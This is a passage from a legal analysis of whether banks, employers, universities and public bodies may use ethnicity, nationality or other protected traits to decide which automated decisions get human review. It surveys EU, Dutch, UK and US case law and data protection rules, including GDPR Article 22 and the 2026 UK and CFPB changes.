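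The Danish ruling is difficult to reconcile with the CJEU's guidance, which de Vries and Ganty had read as leaving very little room for it. The CJEU did leave the final assessment to national courts, and Frederik Waage, a law professor at the University of Southern Denmark, told Reuters that the Danish judges were making full use of that leeway. The tenants' lawyer, Eddie Khawaja, said the judges had looked more at the wording of the law than at how it worked in practice. An organisation that used the Danish category to trigger human review could rely on the ruling in Denmark. Elsewhere in the EU it would run a considerable risk, because courts there must follow the CJEU's interpretation but not the Danish court's application of it.

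The tenants lost on indirect discrimination because, according to B.T., the court found nothing in the case to establish that the evictions put particular ethnic groups at a disadvantage. Under Article 8 of the Directive, as the CJEU set out in Slagelse, claimants must present facts that suggest discrimination before the other side has to prove that there was none. National rules may let claimants use statistics for this first step. Someone referred for review by an automated system is usually in a worse position than a tenant, who knows which neighbours received notice. An applicant generally cannot find out how many people from other groups were referred unless the organisation publishes its referral rates or a court orders it to disclose them.

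### Nationality and birthplace outside the Directive

The Directive does not cover discrimination by nationality, but the EU treaties separately prohibit it against citizens of other EU countries. In Huber (2008), the CJEU ruled that Germany could not keep a central register of resident citizens of other EU countries to fight crime when it had no such register of Germans. A benefits model that adds risk points for lacking the host country's citizenship has the same problem when the claimant is a citizen of another EU country. Claimants who are not EU citizens cannot rely on the treaty prohibition.

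Britain's Equality Act 2010 goes further, because its definition of race includes nationality and national origins. A British bank that sent foreign nationals to a fraud team would discriminate directly. The law on birthplace is less clear, but a bank with the Danish lender's rule would probably at least have to justify it. In the Elias case (2006), the government had offered £10,000 to British civilians interned by Japan during the Second World War if they, a parent or a grandparent had been born in the UK. The Court of Appeal held that this was indirect rather than direct discrimination by national origin, and that the government had failed to justify it. British courts may also consider Slagelse, though CJEU rulings made after 2020 do not bind them.

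### When officials choose whom to question

Immigration officers also use triggers to decide which passengers to question more closely. In 2001 British officers began interviewing passengers at Prague Airport before they boarded flights to the UK, to stop people who intended to claim asylum. Most Czech asylum seekers were Roma. Officers questioned Roma for longer and more sceptically than other passengers. According to the figures before the court, a Roma passenger was about 400 times as likely to be refused as a non-Roma passenger.

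A majority of the Court of Appeal accepted this, reasoning that the officers were responding to a real difference because Roma were much more likely than other travellers to seek asylum. The House of Lords reversed the decision in 2004, in R (European Roma Rights Centre) v Immigration Officer at Prague Airport. Lady Hale explained that the officers were more sceptical of certain passengers only because those passengers were Roma, and that this was treatment on racial grounds even if the generalisation about Roma was true.

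Under the ruling, an agency may not treat each foreign national as more suspicious, even if it proves that foreign nationals submit wrong claims more often than citizens do. This defeats the most common defence of a fraud profile. The ruling also shows that harsher questioning can be less favourable treatment in itself, whether or not the claim is refused.

British law lets ministers authorise distinctions by nationality and ethnic or national origin in immigration control, but they did not rely on that power in Prague. The Equality Act 2010 contains a similar exception. If the High Court had ruled on the Home Office's visa streaming tool, its decision would probably have depended partly on whether a valid authorisation covered the tool. Banks and benefits offices have no equivalent power.

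Dutch courts faced a harder question, because the border police used ethnicity as one sign among several. Mpanzu Bamenga, then a city councillor, was stopped at Eindhoven airport when returning from a conference in Rome. DutchNews.nl's *Border checks on the basis of ethnicity are not discriminatory, court says* (2021) reports that he matched a profile of a "Nigerian money smuggler", which included wearing a suit and walking fast. He, another citizen, Amnesty International and other organisations sued. The district court in The Hague ruled against them, holding that ethnicity could play some part in a selection without making it discriminatory.

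The Hague Court of Appeal overturned that judgment in February 2023 and prohibited the border police from taking race into account in these checks. Because the Directive does not govern border control, the court applied human rights law, under which a state can try to justify treating people differently by race if it has very weighty reasons. The court found no such reasons, and the checks were unlawful even though the police also considered clothing, routes and behaviour. The same reasoning would rule out ethnicity as even a minor input to a risk score.

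### The Dutch framework for risk profiles

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body, published a framework to help organisations assess the risk profiles they use. Its notice *New review framework against discrimination by risk profiling* (2025), issued under the English name Human Rights Board, says the framework applies to companies such as banks as well as to public bodies. The framework covers selection from files, as in a tax office, and selection on the spot, as when an officer decides whom to stop.

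The clearest rule is that organisations may not use skin colour or ethnic background to select people for general checks (those made without a specific suspicion about the person). Under the framework, criteria that look neutral can also discriminate, so it provides standards for testing whether a profile is legitimate and precautions to prevent discrimination. Following it, the student finance agency would have examined the effect of its criteria before sending inspectors to anyone's home.

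In 2024 the institute found that ING had discriminated against two customers by blocking and verifying their payments because of a non-Dutch-sounding name. A name is a single feature, much like the birthplace on Huskic's licence, but Dutch equality law uses a broad concept of race, and the Directive sets only a minimum level of protection. A Dutch bank therefore cannot assume that a check is lawful just because it resembles the one in Jyske Finans.

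The institute's opinions do not bind the courts, and its framework assumes that organisations will continue to profile people. The State Commission later went further and advised halting data-driven profiling.

### When positive action is allowed

Offering human review only to refused minority applicants is direct discrimination against the other refused applicants, unless an exception applies. This is true however strong the evidence that the model underrates minority applicants.

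Article 5 of the Directive allows EU countries to adopt measures that prevent or compensate for disadvantages linked to ethnic origin. It refers to countries, so a private lender needs a basis in national law to take such measures on its own. The CJEU set the limits of such measures in cases about sex and public employment, and no ruling has applied those limits to the review of automated decisions.

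The leading case against preferences is Kalanke (1995). A man and a woman were equally qualified for a management post in the city of Bremen's parks department. Bremen's law automatically gave the job to the woman because women were under-represented at that level. The CJEU held that a rule giving women "absolute and unconditional priority" went beyond equal opportunity and imposed the result. Two years later, in Marschall, the court accepted a similar preference because the employer still had to assess each candidate individually and could choose the man for reasons specific to him.

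Abrahamsson (2000) concerned a stronger preference. Swedish rules required universities to appoint a sufficiently qualified candidate of the under-represented sex over a better-qualified candidate of the other sex, unless the difference in qualifications was so great that the appointment would not be objective. The CJEU found this preference disproportionate, even if it applied to only a few posts.

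In Badeck (2000), the CJEU upheld a rule in the German state of Hesse that required public employers to interview at least as many women as men, or all the women who applied, in fields where women were under-represented. The rule covered only women who met the conditions for the post. The CJEU accepted it because it gave qualified women a further opportunity without deciding who got the job.

### Is a second look more like an interview or a quota?

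A guaranteed second look shares the main feature that made the Hesse rule lawful. The reviewer rereads the file, applies the same standard as for everybody else, and may still refuse, so nobody gets a loan because of their ethnicity. A lender that required a score of 0.45 from minority applicants and 0.50 from everyone else would be closer to Abrahamsson, because it would approve some minority applicants with lower scores than people it refused. The lender could argue that its scores are too low for minority applicants, but it would again have to assume that each applicant resembles the group's average.

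A second look is in one respect easier to defend than a job interview, because it need not put anyone else at a disadvantage. A bank with enough money to lend can approve a minority applicant on review without refusing anyone else, but only one candidate can get a job, so helping one interviewee reduces the others' chances.

The comparison with Badeck is weaker when reviewers have little time. If the lender with 200 second looks gave them all to group B, nobody in group A could have a mistake corrected. That would be a quota on reviews, though not on loans. The Hesse rule still allowed men to be interviewed, so an exclusive trigger goes further than anything the CJEU approved in Badeck.

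That judgment also suggests a compromise. The CJEU allowed Hesse to reserve at least half of certain training places for women, partly because men could train elsewhere. The lender could similarly reserve half of its reviews for group B and give the rest to group A. If reviewers reversed 40% of the wrong refusals they saw in each group, the wrong-refusal rates would be 4.5% in A and 8% in B, compared with 5% and 6% if every review went to B. The compromise narrows the gap less, but it gives members of A some chance of having a wrong refusal corrected. It would be easier still to defend if people in A could also request a review.

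A court would then ask whether the measure is proportionate. The lender would need evidence that the model refuses qualified members of B more often than qualified members of A, and that reviewers correct those refusals. If reviewers correct far fewer of B's wrong refusals than of A's, the trigger disadvantages A for little benefit to B. The lender should also have considered measures that do not use ethnicity, such as obtaining foreign credit records or reviewing everyone who scores just below the threshold. Collecting ethnicity data for the trigger raises separate questions under data protection law.

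### British rules on protective triggers

Britain gives private organisations a more direct route. If an organisation reasonably thinks that people who share a protected characteristic suffer a disadvantage connected to it, section 158 of the Equality Act 2010 lets the organisation take proportionate action to help them overcome that disadvantage. In R (Z) v Hackney London Borough Council (2020), the Supreme Court relied partly on this section to uphold a charity's policy of giving its housing to Orthodox Jewish families, even though this excluded other families in need. The court accepted that a proportionate measure may use a general rule without weighing each excluded person's circumstances. Giving one group's loan refusals a second look withholds much less from other people than that policy did, so a bank with good evidence would have a reasonable argument that the review is lawful.

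In recruitment, however, section 159 allows an employer to favour somebody from a disadvantaged group only if the candidates are equally qualified, and it forbids a standing policy of favouring the group. The section applies to more favourable treatment in connection with recruitment, which seems to include choosing whom to shortlist. An employer whose software automatically sent every rejected ethnic minority applicant, and nobody else, to a human reviewer would have such a policy. The interview guarantee that the CJEU upheld in Badeck might therefore be unlawful in Britain if an employer adopted it for women or an ethnic minority.

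Disability is the main exception, because under British law treating disabled people more favourably is not disability discrimination against non-disabled people. A bank or an employer can therefore give every refused disabled applicant a second review without proving that the measure is proportionate. It might have a duty to do so, as a reasonable adjustment, if the automated process puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. The exception covers only triggers that help disabled people, so an employer that sent disabled applicants to a slower and more sceptical review would still be discriminating against them.

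## Is group-based referral lawful in the United States?

In most settings, an organisation that uses race to decide whom to send to human review probably breaks US law, whether it wants to check people more closely or to protect them. The United States has no general counterpart to the positive action that EU and UK law allow. It has a few narrow exceptions, which courts and federal agencies have limited further since 2023.

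Which law applies depends on who runs the system. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers lenders. Home loans also fall under the Fair Housing Act. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause binds public bodies, and Title VI of the 1964 Act applies the same standard on race to private organisations that take federal money, including most universities.

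### Is a referral a harm?

Suppose an employer's software sends only women's promotions to a sceptical second reviewer. The employer might argue that this harms nobody until the reviewer refuses someone a promotion. Before 2024, many federal courts would have been open to this argument because they dismissed claims unless the harm was significant.

The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024). A police sergeant said her department had moved her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. She kept her rank and pay but lost a take-home car and a regular schedule. The court held that an employee must show "some harm" to an identifiable term or condition of employment, but the harm need not be significant.

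It is still unclear whether closer checking counts. In *When Is Discrimination Harmful?*, Sperino (2025) collected the lower-court decisions that followed and found them inconsistent. One judge ruled that an employer had not disadvantaged a man by asking a colleague to record the man's work and attendance. Sperino criticises the judge for giving no reason and not considering whether a jury might disagree. Courts have split on whether threatening discipline is enough, and some do not count an action that the employer later withdrew. If a court applied this last approach to referrals, it might dismiss a woman's claim because the reviewer eventually confirmed her promotion.

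Justice Kavanaugh's separate opinion in *Muldrow* would have avoided these disputes. He wrote that "the discrimination is harm", so an employee would need to prove only the difference in treatment. The majority did not go that far. The law is stricter for age discrimination by federal agencies against their own staff, since the Supreme Court held in *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020) that both the process and the outcome must be free of age discrimination.

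Job applicants can also argue that extra scrutiny violates Title VII's ban on classifying applicants by a protected characteristic in a way that would "deprive or tend to deprive" them of opportunities. Sperino notes that courts have largely ignored this provision in disparate treatment cases. The provision fits extra scrutiny well, because a trigger that uses sex classifies applicants by sex, and a reviewer who can only turn approvals into rejections tends to deprive them of jobs.

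When the trigger offers a second look, people who don't get one may complain, and they will often belong to a majority group. Some appeals courts used to demand more evidence from such claimants. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), a heterosexual woman said that her employer had favoured gay colleagues over her. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the extra requirement (SCOTUSblog, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*), relying on Title VII's protection of "any individual" (Dechert, *Supreme Court Unanimously Rejects Heightened Pleading Requirements for “Majority Group” Discrimination Claims*). If an employer rereads only Black applicants' rejected applications, a rejected white applicant can therefore sue on the same terms as a Black applicant could if the rule were reversed.

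Lenders have less room to argue about harm, because ECOA covers every aspect of a credit transaction. In 1994 ten federal agencies issued a joint policy statement on lending discrimination. In one of its examples, a lender tells two minority applicants that finding out whether they qualify for a mortgage will take several hours and require an application fee, while non-minority applicants get an answer in minutes for free. The agencies considered this a violation of both ECOA and the Fair Housing Act, even though the example mentions no refusal. A trigger that moved one ethnic group's applications from an instant decision to a slow manual queue would create much the same difference in treatment.

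The same statement gives the example of the two couples with adverse credit reports, only one of whom got to discuss its report with the lender. A lender has no duty to offer such a conversation, but if it does offer one, it must do so without regard to race. Withholding a second look can therefore be disparate treatment.

### Separate readers in university admissions

Universities used group-based triggers long before banks had software that could refer a case. Three admissions cases involved a separate or additional human reading triggered partly by race. The final ruling in each concerned the whole admissions programme, so none settles whether the reading alone would have been lawful.

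The medical school at the University of California, Davis, automatically rejected ordinary applicants whose college grades averaged below 2.5 out of 4. This cut-off did not apply to members of certain minority groups who asked for special consideration. A separate committee read their files, interviewed some of them, and recommended candidates for 16 of the 100 places. The main committee did not compare these candidates with other applicants. The school rejected Allan Bakke, a white applicant, in 1973, when four of the 16 places were still empty, and again in 1974.

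In Regents of the University of California v. Bakke (1978), five justices found the programme unlawful and ordered the school to admit Bakke. Four relied on Title VI alone, while Justice Powell also relied on the Constitution. Powell said the programme's "principal evil" was its denial of individual consideration without regard to race. He would have allowed a university to count race as a "plus" in an applicant's file if every applicant competed for every place. He did not rule separately on the second committee or the exemption from the grade cut-off, but he treated Bakke's exclusion from part of the competition as an injury, whether or not Bakke would have won a place.

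The University of Texas law school used a system much closer to a modern referral band. It combined grades and test scores into an index, which it used to sort applicants into presumptive admissions, presumptive denials, and a middle group whose files the admissions committee read. In March 1992 the cut-offs for Texas residents were as follows.

| Applicants | Presumptively denied | Read by committee members | Presumptively admitted |
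|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Mexican American | 179 or below | 180–188 | 189 or above |
| All others | 192 or below | 193–198 | 199 or above |

With a score of 185, a Black applicant's file went to readers, while a white applicant was placed among the presumptive denials. In the middle group, three committee members met to discuss every Black and Mexican American applicant, while the other files went out in stacks of about thirty to readers who each had a limited number of votes.

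The trial judge in Hopwood v. Texas accepted that the school could give some weight to race, but held that it had acted unlawfully by not comparing each applicant with the whole pool. In 1996 the federal appeals court went further and held that the school could not consider race at all to achieve a diverse class. The court therefore did not need to decide whether a separate subcommittee could ever be lawful. In Grutter v. Bollinger (2003), the Supreme Court rejected the appeals court's position on diversity and upheld the University of Michigan law school's policy of reading every file and treating race as one consideration among many.

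On the same day, the Supreme Court struck down Michigan's undergraduate admissions system in *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003). Applicants earned points for grades, test scores and other factors, and members of under-represented minorities automatically received 20 points, a fifth of the points that guaranteed admission. From 1999, admissions counsellors could also flag an application for a review committee if the applicant was academically prepared, had a minimum score, and had a quality the university valued in its incoming class. Under-represented race was one such quality, as were high class rank and an unusual life experience.

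The court objected that individual review was the exception and came only after the 20 points had decided the outcome for almost every minimally qualified minority applicant. It did not condemn the flags. Justice O'Connor called the committee "a kind of afterthought". A dissenting Supreme Court justice replied that the committee could examine any number of applicants, including non-minority ones, and that a trial court should find out how the committee worked before anyone dismissed it.

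The university also argued that it had too many applications to read each one closely. According to the official summary, the Supreme Court answered that administrative difficulty does not make an otherwise unconstitutional system lawful. Organisations usually automate decisions because they have too many cases to review closely, but a public body can't defend a racial trigger by saying it lacks the staff to review everybody.

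### What changed in 2023

After *Gratz*, a university could still argue that more human review made its use of race lawful. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (*SFFA*, 2023), the Supreme Court rejected the admissions systems of Harvard and the University of North Carolina even though human readers considered every applicant individually.

The court found that the universities' goals were too vague for a court to measure and that their programmes had no logical end point. It also found that they used race as a negative for some applicants, because places were limited and a benefit to one person came at another's expense, and that they relied on stereotypes by treating race in itself as information about a person. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, and a university may give credit for the courage or determination that an essay shows. A university could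 therefore have a person read every essay, but it could not safely choose which essays a person reads by the race an applicant ticked on a form.

Harvard's admissions process included a step that resembles extra scrutiny. Near the end, Harvard put tentatively admitted applicants it was thinking of cutting on a "lop list", which showed only four facts about each of them, including race. The court described this step but didn't rule on it separately.

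A bank could reply that, unlike a university place, a human review for one applicant need not disadvantage another unless reviews are scarce. The objection to stereotypes would still apply, because the trigger treats every member of a group as someone the model may have underrated.

SFFA does not directly govern private employers or banks, but other courts have extended its approach to private funding. Section 1981, another federal law, forbids racial discrimination in making contracts. In 2024 a federal appeals court relied on it to halt a grant competition that the Fearless Fund, a venture capital firm, had opened only to businesses owned by Black women. A loan is also a contract, so a rule that gives only one racial group another chance at a loan could face the same challenge.

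One exception in SFFA might help a public agency. It covers remedies for specific, identified discrimination that broke the law. If an agency's own system had unlawfully refused Black claimants, reviewing those refusals would be easier to defend than permanently referring every Black claimant for human review.

### Does the ban on different cutoff scores reach a referral band?

Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting scores, using different cutoff scores, or otherwise altering the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this rule in 1991, largely because government employment offices had been ranking job seekers against members of their own racial group and sending employers the resulting percentiles.

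Suppose an employer's software rejects applicants who score below 60 on a test, advances those who score above 75, and sends the rest to a recruiter. The employer learns that the test underrates one ethnic group and lowers the rejection cutoff for that group to 50. An applicant from that group who scores 55 now goes to the recruiter, while the software still rejects anyone else with the same score.

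A court would probably find a violation, although it would first have to accept that the software's score is an employment-related test. The employer has used two cutoffs for automatic rejection, since 60 decides who fails for most applicants but not for all. The employer could argue that it has changed no scores, that the recruiter holds everyone to the same standard, and that the band is not a cutoff because it decides only whose application a person reads, not who passes. But the statute contains no exception for a cutoff that leads to human review.

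The employer might instead keep the cutoff at 60 for everyone and give every rejected applicant from the group a second review. The 1991 rule applies less clearly here because there is only one cutoff. Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment still applies, and rejected applicants from other groups could rely on *Ames*.

Courts have allowed some departures from a single ranking. In 2001 a federal appeals court let Chicago's fire department treat candidates with similar scores as tied, because small score differences meant little. The court added that such bands would be unlawful if an employer adopted them to make Black candidates' scores look higher. In Bauer v. Lynch (2016), another appeals court accepted that the FBI could require 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees, because the two numbers represented the same level of fitness. The court relied on physical differences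 between the sexes, so the ruling offers little support for separate bands by race.

### Correcting a result after seeing it

Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) is the main obstacle for employers that find a racial disparity and want to correct it. The city of New Haven tested firefighters for promotion in 2003. White candidates did much better, and no Black candidate could have been promoted immediately. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

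The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the city had discriminated against them. An employer may take a race-conscious step of this kind only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A disparity in the results is not enough; the city would have needed strong evidence that the tests were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. The court also reasoned that if an employer may not rescore a test by race, it may not take the larger step of discarding the test to get a different racial result.

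However, under *Ricci*, employers may still consider, before a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The timing of a decision to trigger human review therefore matters. An employer that studies past errors by race and then has a recruiter check every score between 50 and 60 has set a rule in advance that applies to everyone. An employer that looks at this week's rejections, dislikes the racial balance and sends only the minority applicants back to a recruiter is much closer to what New Haven did.

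An employer might also rely on older cases that permit voluntary affirmative action. In Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987), a California county promoted a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. The Supreme Court upheld the decision because women held none of the 238 jobs in that category, and the plan was temporary and did not unnecessarily harm men. A second look harms other applicants less than that promotion harmed the man. But the precedent concerns an imbalance in the workforce, not a test's error rates, and many lawyers doubt that the current Court would extend it.

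### Second reviews of refused loans

Federal guidance has accepted a protective trigger most openly in lending. The 1994 policy statement allows a lender to limit second reviews to refused applicants from a protected class, as long as the reviews only check that the lender applied its standards evenly. The lender may compare these applicants' files with the approved files of similar applicants from outside the class, but it may not apply different standards to the refused applicants or apply the same standards differently. The agencies also listed second reviews of refused applications, without regard to protected characteristics, among the measures that the Department of Justice may seek from a lender that has discriminated.

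The statement was written for loan officers who might treat similar people differently. A model gives two applicants with identical files the same score, so comparing its refusals with its approvals will usually show no inconsistency. In the opening bank example, the model gives the woman a score of 0.58, although 75% of people like her repay. A reviewer who compares her file with others that scored 0.58 will find that the bank treated them all alike.

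To correct her score, the reviewer would need new information, perhaps from phoning her about a missed payment or asking for foreign credit records. If the bank does this only for her ethnic group, it is offering a different level of assistance based on ethnicity, which the policy statement generally treats as a violation whatever the motive. The review that the agencies clearly permit is therefore the least likely to help her. That review is still useful where staff can override the model, because they may do so more readily for some applicants than for others.

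The agencies also suggested second reviews that do not depend on a protected class. A lender may review every proposed refusal, a sample of them, or all those within an income range. Lenders may also find these reviews easier to run because they do not require data on race. Mortgage lenders collect that data for monitoring, but federal rules generally bar lenders from asking about race for most other consumer loans, except to test their own compliance.

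The policy statement creates no legal rights and does not bind courts. It is also much older than SFFA and *Ames*. A refused white applicant could argue that a review has value even if the standard never changes, because it might catch a mistake.

### The 2026 credit rule

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rewrote parts of Regulation B, which implements ECOA. The new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21, 2026. It does not mention second review programmes, but it affects them in at least two ways.

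The change restricts special purpose credit programmes, an exception Congress created so that lenders could serve people who would otherwise be denied credit. A for-profit lender may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible. It may still use another protected characteristic, such as religion or marital status, but only with evidence that each borrower would otherwise have been refused credit because of that characteristic. Previously, a bank could have tried to defend a more generous review for a minority group as part of such a programme. In June 2026 the CFPB also withdrew its guidance on designing these programmes, calling it "now outdated", as Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* reported.

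The rule could also undermine the usual advice to replace a protected characteristic with a neutral one. According to the CFPB's official commentary, a neutral criterion can still be unlawful if it works as a proxy and the lender designed or applied it "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. For example, a bank might give a second look to everyone with less than four years of domestic credit history. It has a good defence if it chose this trigger because short credit histories produce unreliable scores, but the trigger could be disparate treatment if an internal memo shows that the bank wanted to approve more members of one ethnic group. Greenberg Traurig notes that the CFPB still accepts programmes aimed at particular areas or income levels, provided they do not use protected characteristics directly, so it is uncertain how far the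 commentary reaches.

The CFPB also warns in the commentary that disparate treatment "could conceivably occur" when staff use their discretion alongside a credit scoring system. Lenders that adopt human review to avoid discrimination are therefore still responsible for how reviewers behave.

### Who still enforces disparate impact law?

A neutral trigger can send a far larger share of one group to review than of another. The type of decision and the state where it is made increasingly determine whether anyone can challenge that difference as disparate impact.

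The 2026 rule states that ECOA does not provide for disparate impact claims, reversing a position federal regulators had held since 1977. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an analysis by the consumer group National Consumer Law Center, argues that the CFPB has misread the statute and that Congress modelled ECOA on employment law that already recognised such claims. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Loper Bright, judges do not have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so a borrower can still ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading.

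Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, D.C., in May 2026 but, according to NCLC, did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed the second suit in Boston on October 29. NCLC, whose lawyers represent them, announced it in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the second suit as widening an ongoing legal battle.

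Other federal agencies have retreated from disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 directed them to stop using it wherever they could. That September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, decided to close its pending disparate impact complaints. In December the Department of Justice repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive its funding. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation.

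Private claimants can still sue over disparate impact, because Title VII expressly recognises it and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let job applicants over 40 jointly pursue a claim that Workday's screening software had disadvantaged them. Federal law therefore gives more protection to a mortgage applicant whom a neutral trigger sends to a slower queue than to someone applying for a car loan.

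For car loans and credit cards, state law matters more. Greenberg Traurig points to New York and Illinois, where courts and state agencies have interpreted fair lending laws to allow disparate impact claims. New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published its rule, and Maryland wrote protection against discriminatory effects into its fair housing law the following month. Massachusetts had already brought a disparate impact case against the student lender Earnest, which agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at their college.

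### Citizenship, age and disability

Whether US law allows citizenship or immigration status as a trigger depends on who uses it. A state benefits office that added risk points for non-citizens, as the Dutch tax authority did, would have to justify them under the strictest constitutional test. Courts give the federal government much more deference when it distinguishes between citizens and non-citizens. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that Title VII's ban on national-origin discrimination does not by itself prohibit employers from discriminating by citizenship, although they may not use citizenship as a cover for discriminating by national origin. Lenders may consider an applicant's immigration status if it affects their ability to collect the debt.

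Protective triggers are legally safest when they cover older or disabled people. Credit scoring systems may consider age and may favour elderly applicants, but they may not count old age against an applicant. Federal employment law lets employers prefer older workers to younger ones. The Americans with Disabilities Act does not allow claims by people who say they were disadvantaged for not being disabled, so an employer can give every rejected disabled applicant a second look, much as in Britain.

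### Is every race-aware design disparate treatment?

Several legal scholars think developers have become too cautious. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Pauline Kim argues that taking account of race while building a model is not always disparate treatment. A developer may need to know people's race to notice that the training data are unrepresentative or that the model makes more mistakes about one group. Kim argues that correcting such a flaw does not give the group a preference, so the developer does not need to defend the correction as affirmative action.

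In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Deborah Hellman considers a practice closer to group-based referral. If a fact such as unstable housing predicts an outcome well for one racial group and badly for another, a model could use race to set the weight it gives that fact. Hellman argues that this need not be disparate treatment, because race affects how the model weighs other evidence and is not counted for or against anyone. The bank could similarly argue that it uses ethnicity only to identify when a score is unreliable.

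In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Jason Bent argues that even if a race-aware fairness measure needs a defence, employers should be able to defend it under the precedents on voluntary affirmative action. Bent argues that neither *Ricci* nor the ban on different cutoff scores should prevent this.

On the stricter view, an organisation discriminates whenever a person's race changes what happens to that person. This would include giving only one of two refused applicants with the same score a human review because of their race. Under Kavanaugh's position in *Muldrow*, that difference would be a sufficient harm. The CFPB similarly argues that special purpose credit programmes "inherently" discriminate against anyone whose race or sex makes them ineligible. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang, who want developers to be able to correct bias, warned in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that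 courts might treat many common fairness methods as unlawful affirmative action. They thought a remedy would be legally safest if it was proportionate to the organisation's own past discrimination.

All four of these academic works predate SFFA, which makes Hellman's and Bent's arguments riskier to rely on. Kim's argument has held up better because it does not depend on treating two applicants differently. Under Kim's approach, the bank could use past borrowers' ethnicity to discover that its model underrates one group, test several neutral triggers, and choose the one that corrects the most wrong refusals overall. The trigger would not use the woman's ethnicity when she applies.

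A case about a selective public high school in Virginia gives this approach some support. The school board dropped its entrance test and reserved places for the top students at every middle school, partly to increase diversity. Asian American students' share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023 because it applied the same criteria to everyone, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The CFPB's commentary on proxies gives lenders less freedom, so a lender would be wise to record how much each trigger it tested improved the accuracy of its decisions.

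## When does data protection law itself tie human review to sensitive data?

An organisation may also send some people to a human reviewer because data protection law leaves it little choice. In the EU and the UK, the kind of data a decision uses affects whether a machine may make it alone. The bank in the opening example may therefore have to involve a person once its model uses an applicant's note about an illness.

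### Article 22 of the GDPR, step by step

Article 22 applies only if three conditions are met, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining automated decision-making*. There must be a decision about a person, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal effect on the person or affect them in a "similarly significant" way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect.

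European data protection authorities read Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never objects. The exceptions are automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

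Under paragraph 4, even where one of the three exceptions applies, the decision may not be based on special category data unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or the use serves a substantial public interest recognised in law. A bank that offers instant loans might rely on the contract exception to process an applicant's income and missed payments automatically, but that exception alone doesn't let the bank's model use a note about her illness.

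Data can also count as sensitive if it reveals sensitive information indirectly. In 2022 the CJEU held that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner can amount to processing special category data, because the name can reveal sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a model that uses card transactions may be processing health data if they include payments to a clinic.

### Has the Digital Omnibus changed Article 22?

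Article 22 has not changed. The European Commission proposed two sets of amendments in November 2025, both known as the Digital Omnibus. The set on AI is now law, but the set that would amend the GDPR was still before the European Parliament in mid-November 2026, according to *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026).

The Commission wants to loosen the contract exception. At present, the fact that a person could have made the decision just as effectively can count as evidence that automation was not necessary. Under the proposal, that fact would no longer be enough on its own. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected to the proposal, but found in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text among the member states appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position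 in October 2026, but talks on a final text can start only once Parliament has agreed its own (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Even under the Commission's version, a decision that used health data would have to satisfy paragraph 4.

### The UK rule since February 2026

The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has already replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 5, 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation that uses ordinary personal data may now generally let a machine make significant decisions alone. It must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

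Article 22B keeps the restriction for any significant decision based "entirely or partly" on special category data, so a single sensitive input is enough. An organisation can escape the restriction in two ways:

- The person has explicitly consented, and the decision is based entirely on data covered by that consent. If the woman consents to the use of her illness note but not her credit report, and the model uses both, this condition is not met.
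- The decision is necessary for a contract, or the law requires or authorises it, and the use of the data also serves a substantial public interest. UK legislation lists the purposes that can qualify. Insurance is one of them, so an insurer may find it easier than a bank to automate decisions that use health data.

Before 2026, sensitive data already needed extra justification, but ordinary data needed an exception too. The reform has therefore widened the difference between the rules for the two. For many British organisations, whether a file contains sensitive data now determines whether the law requires a person to take part.

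### What happens to applicants who mention an illness

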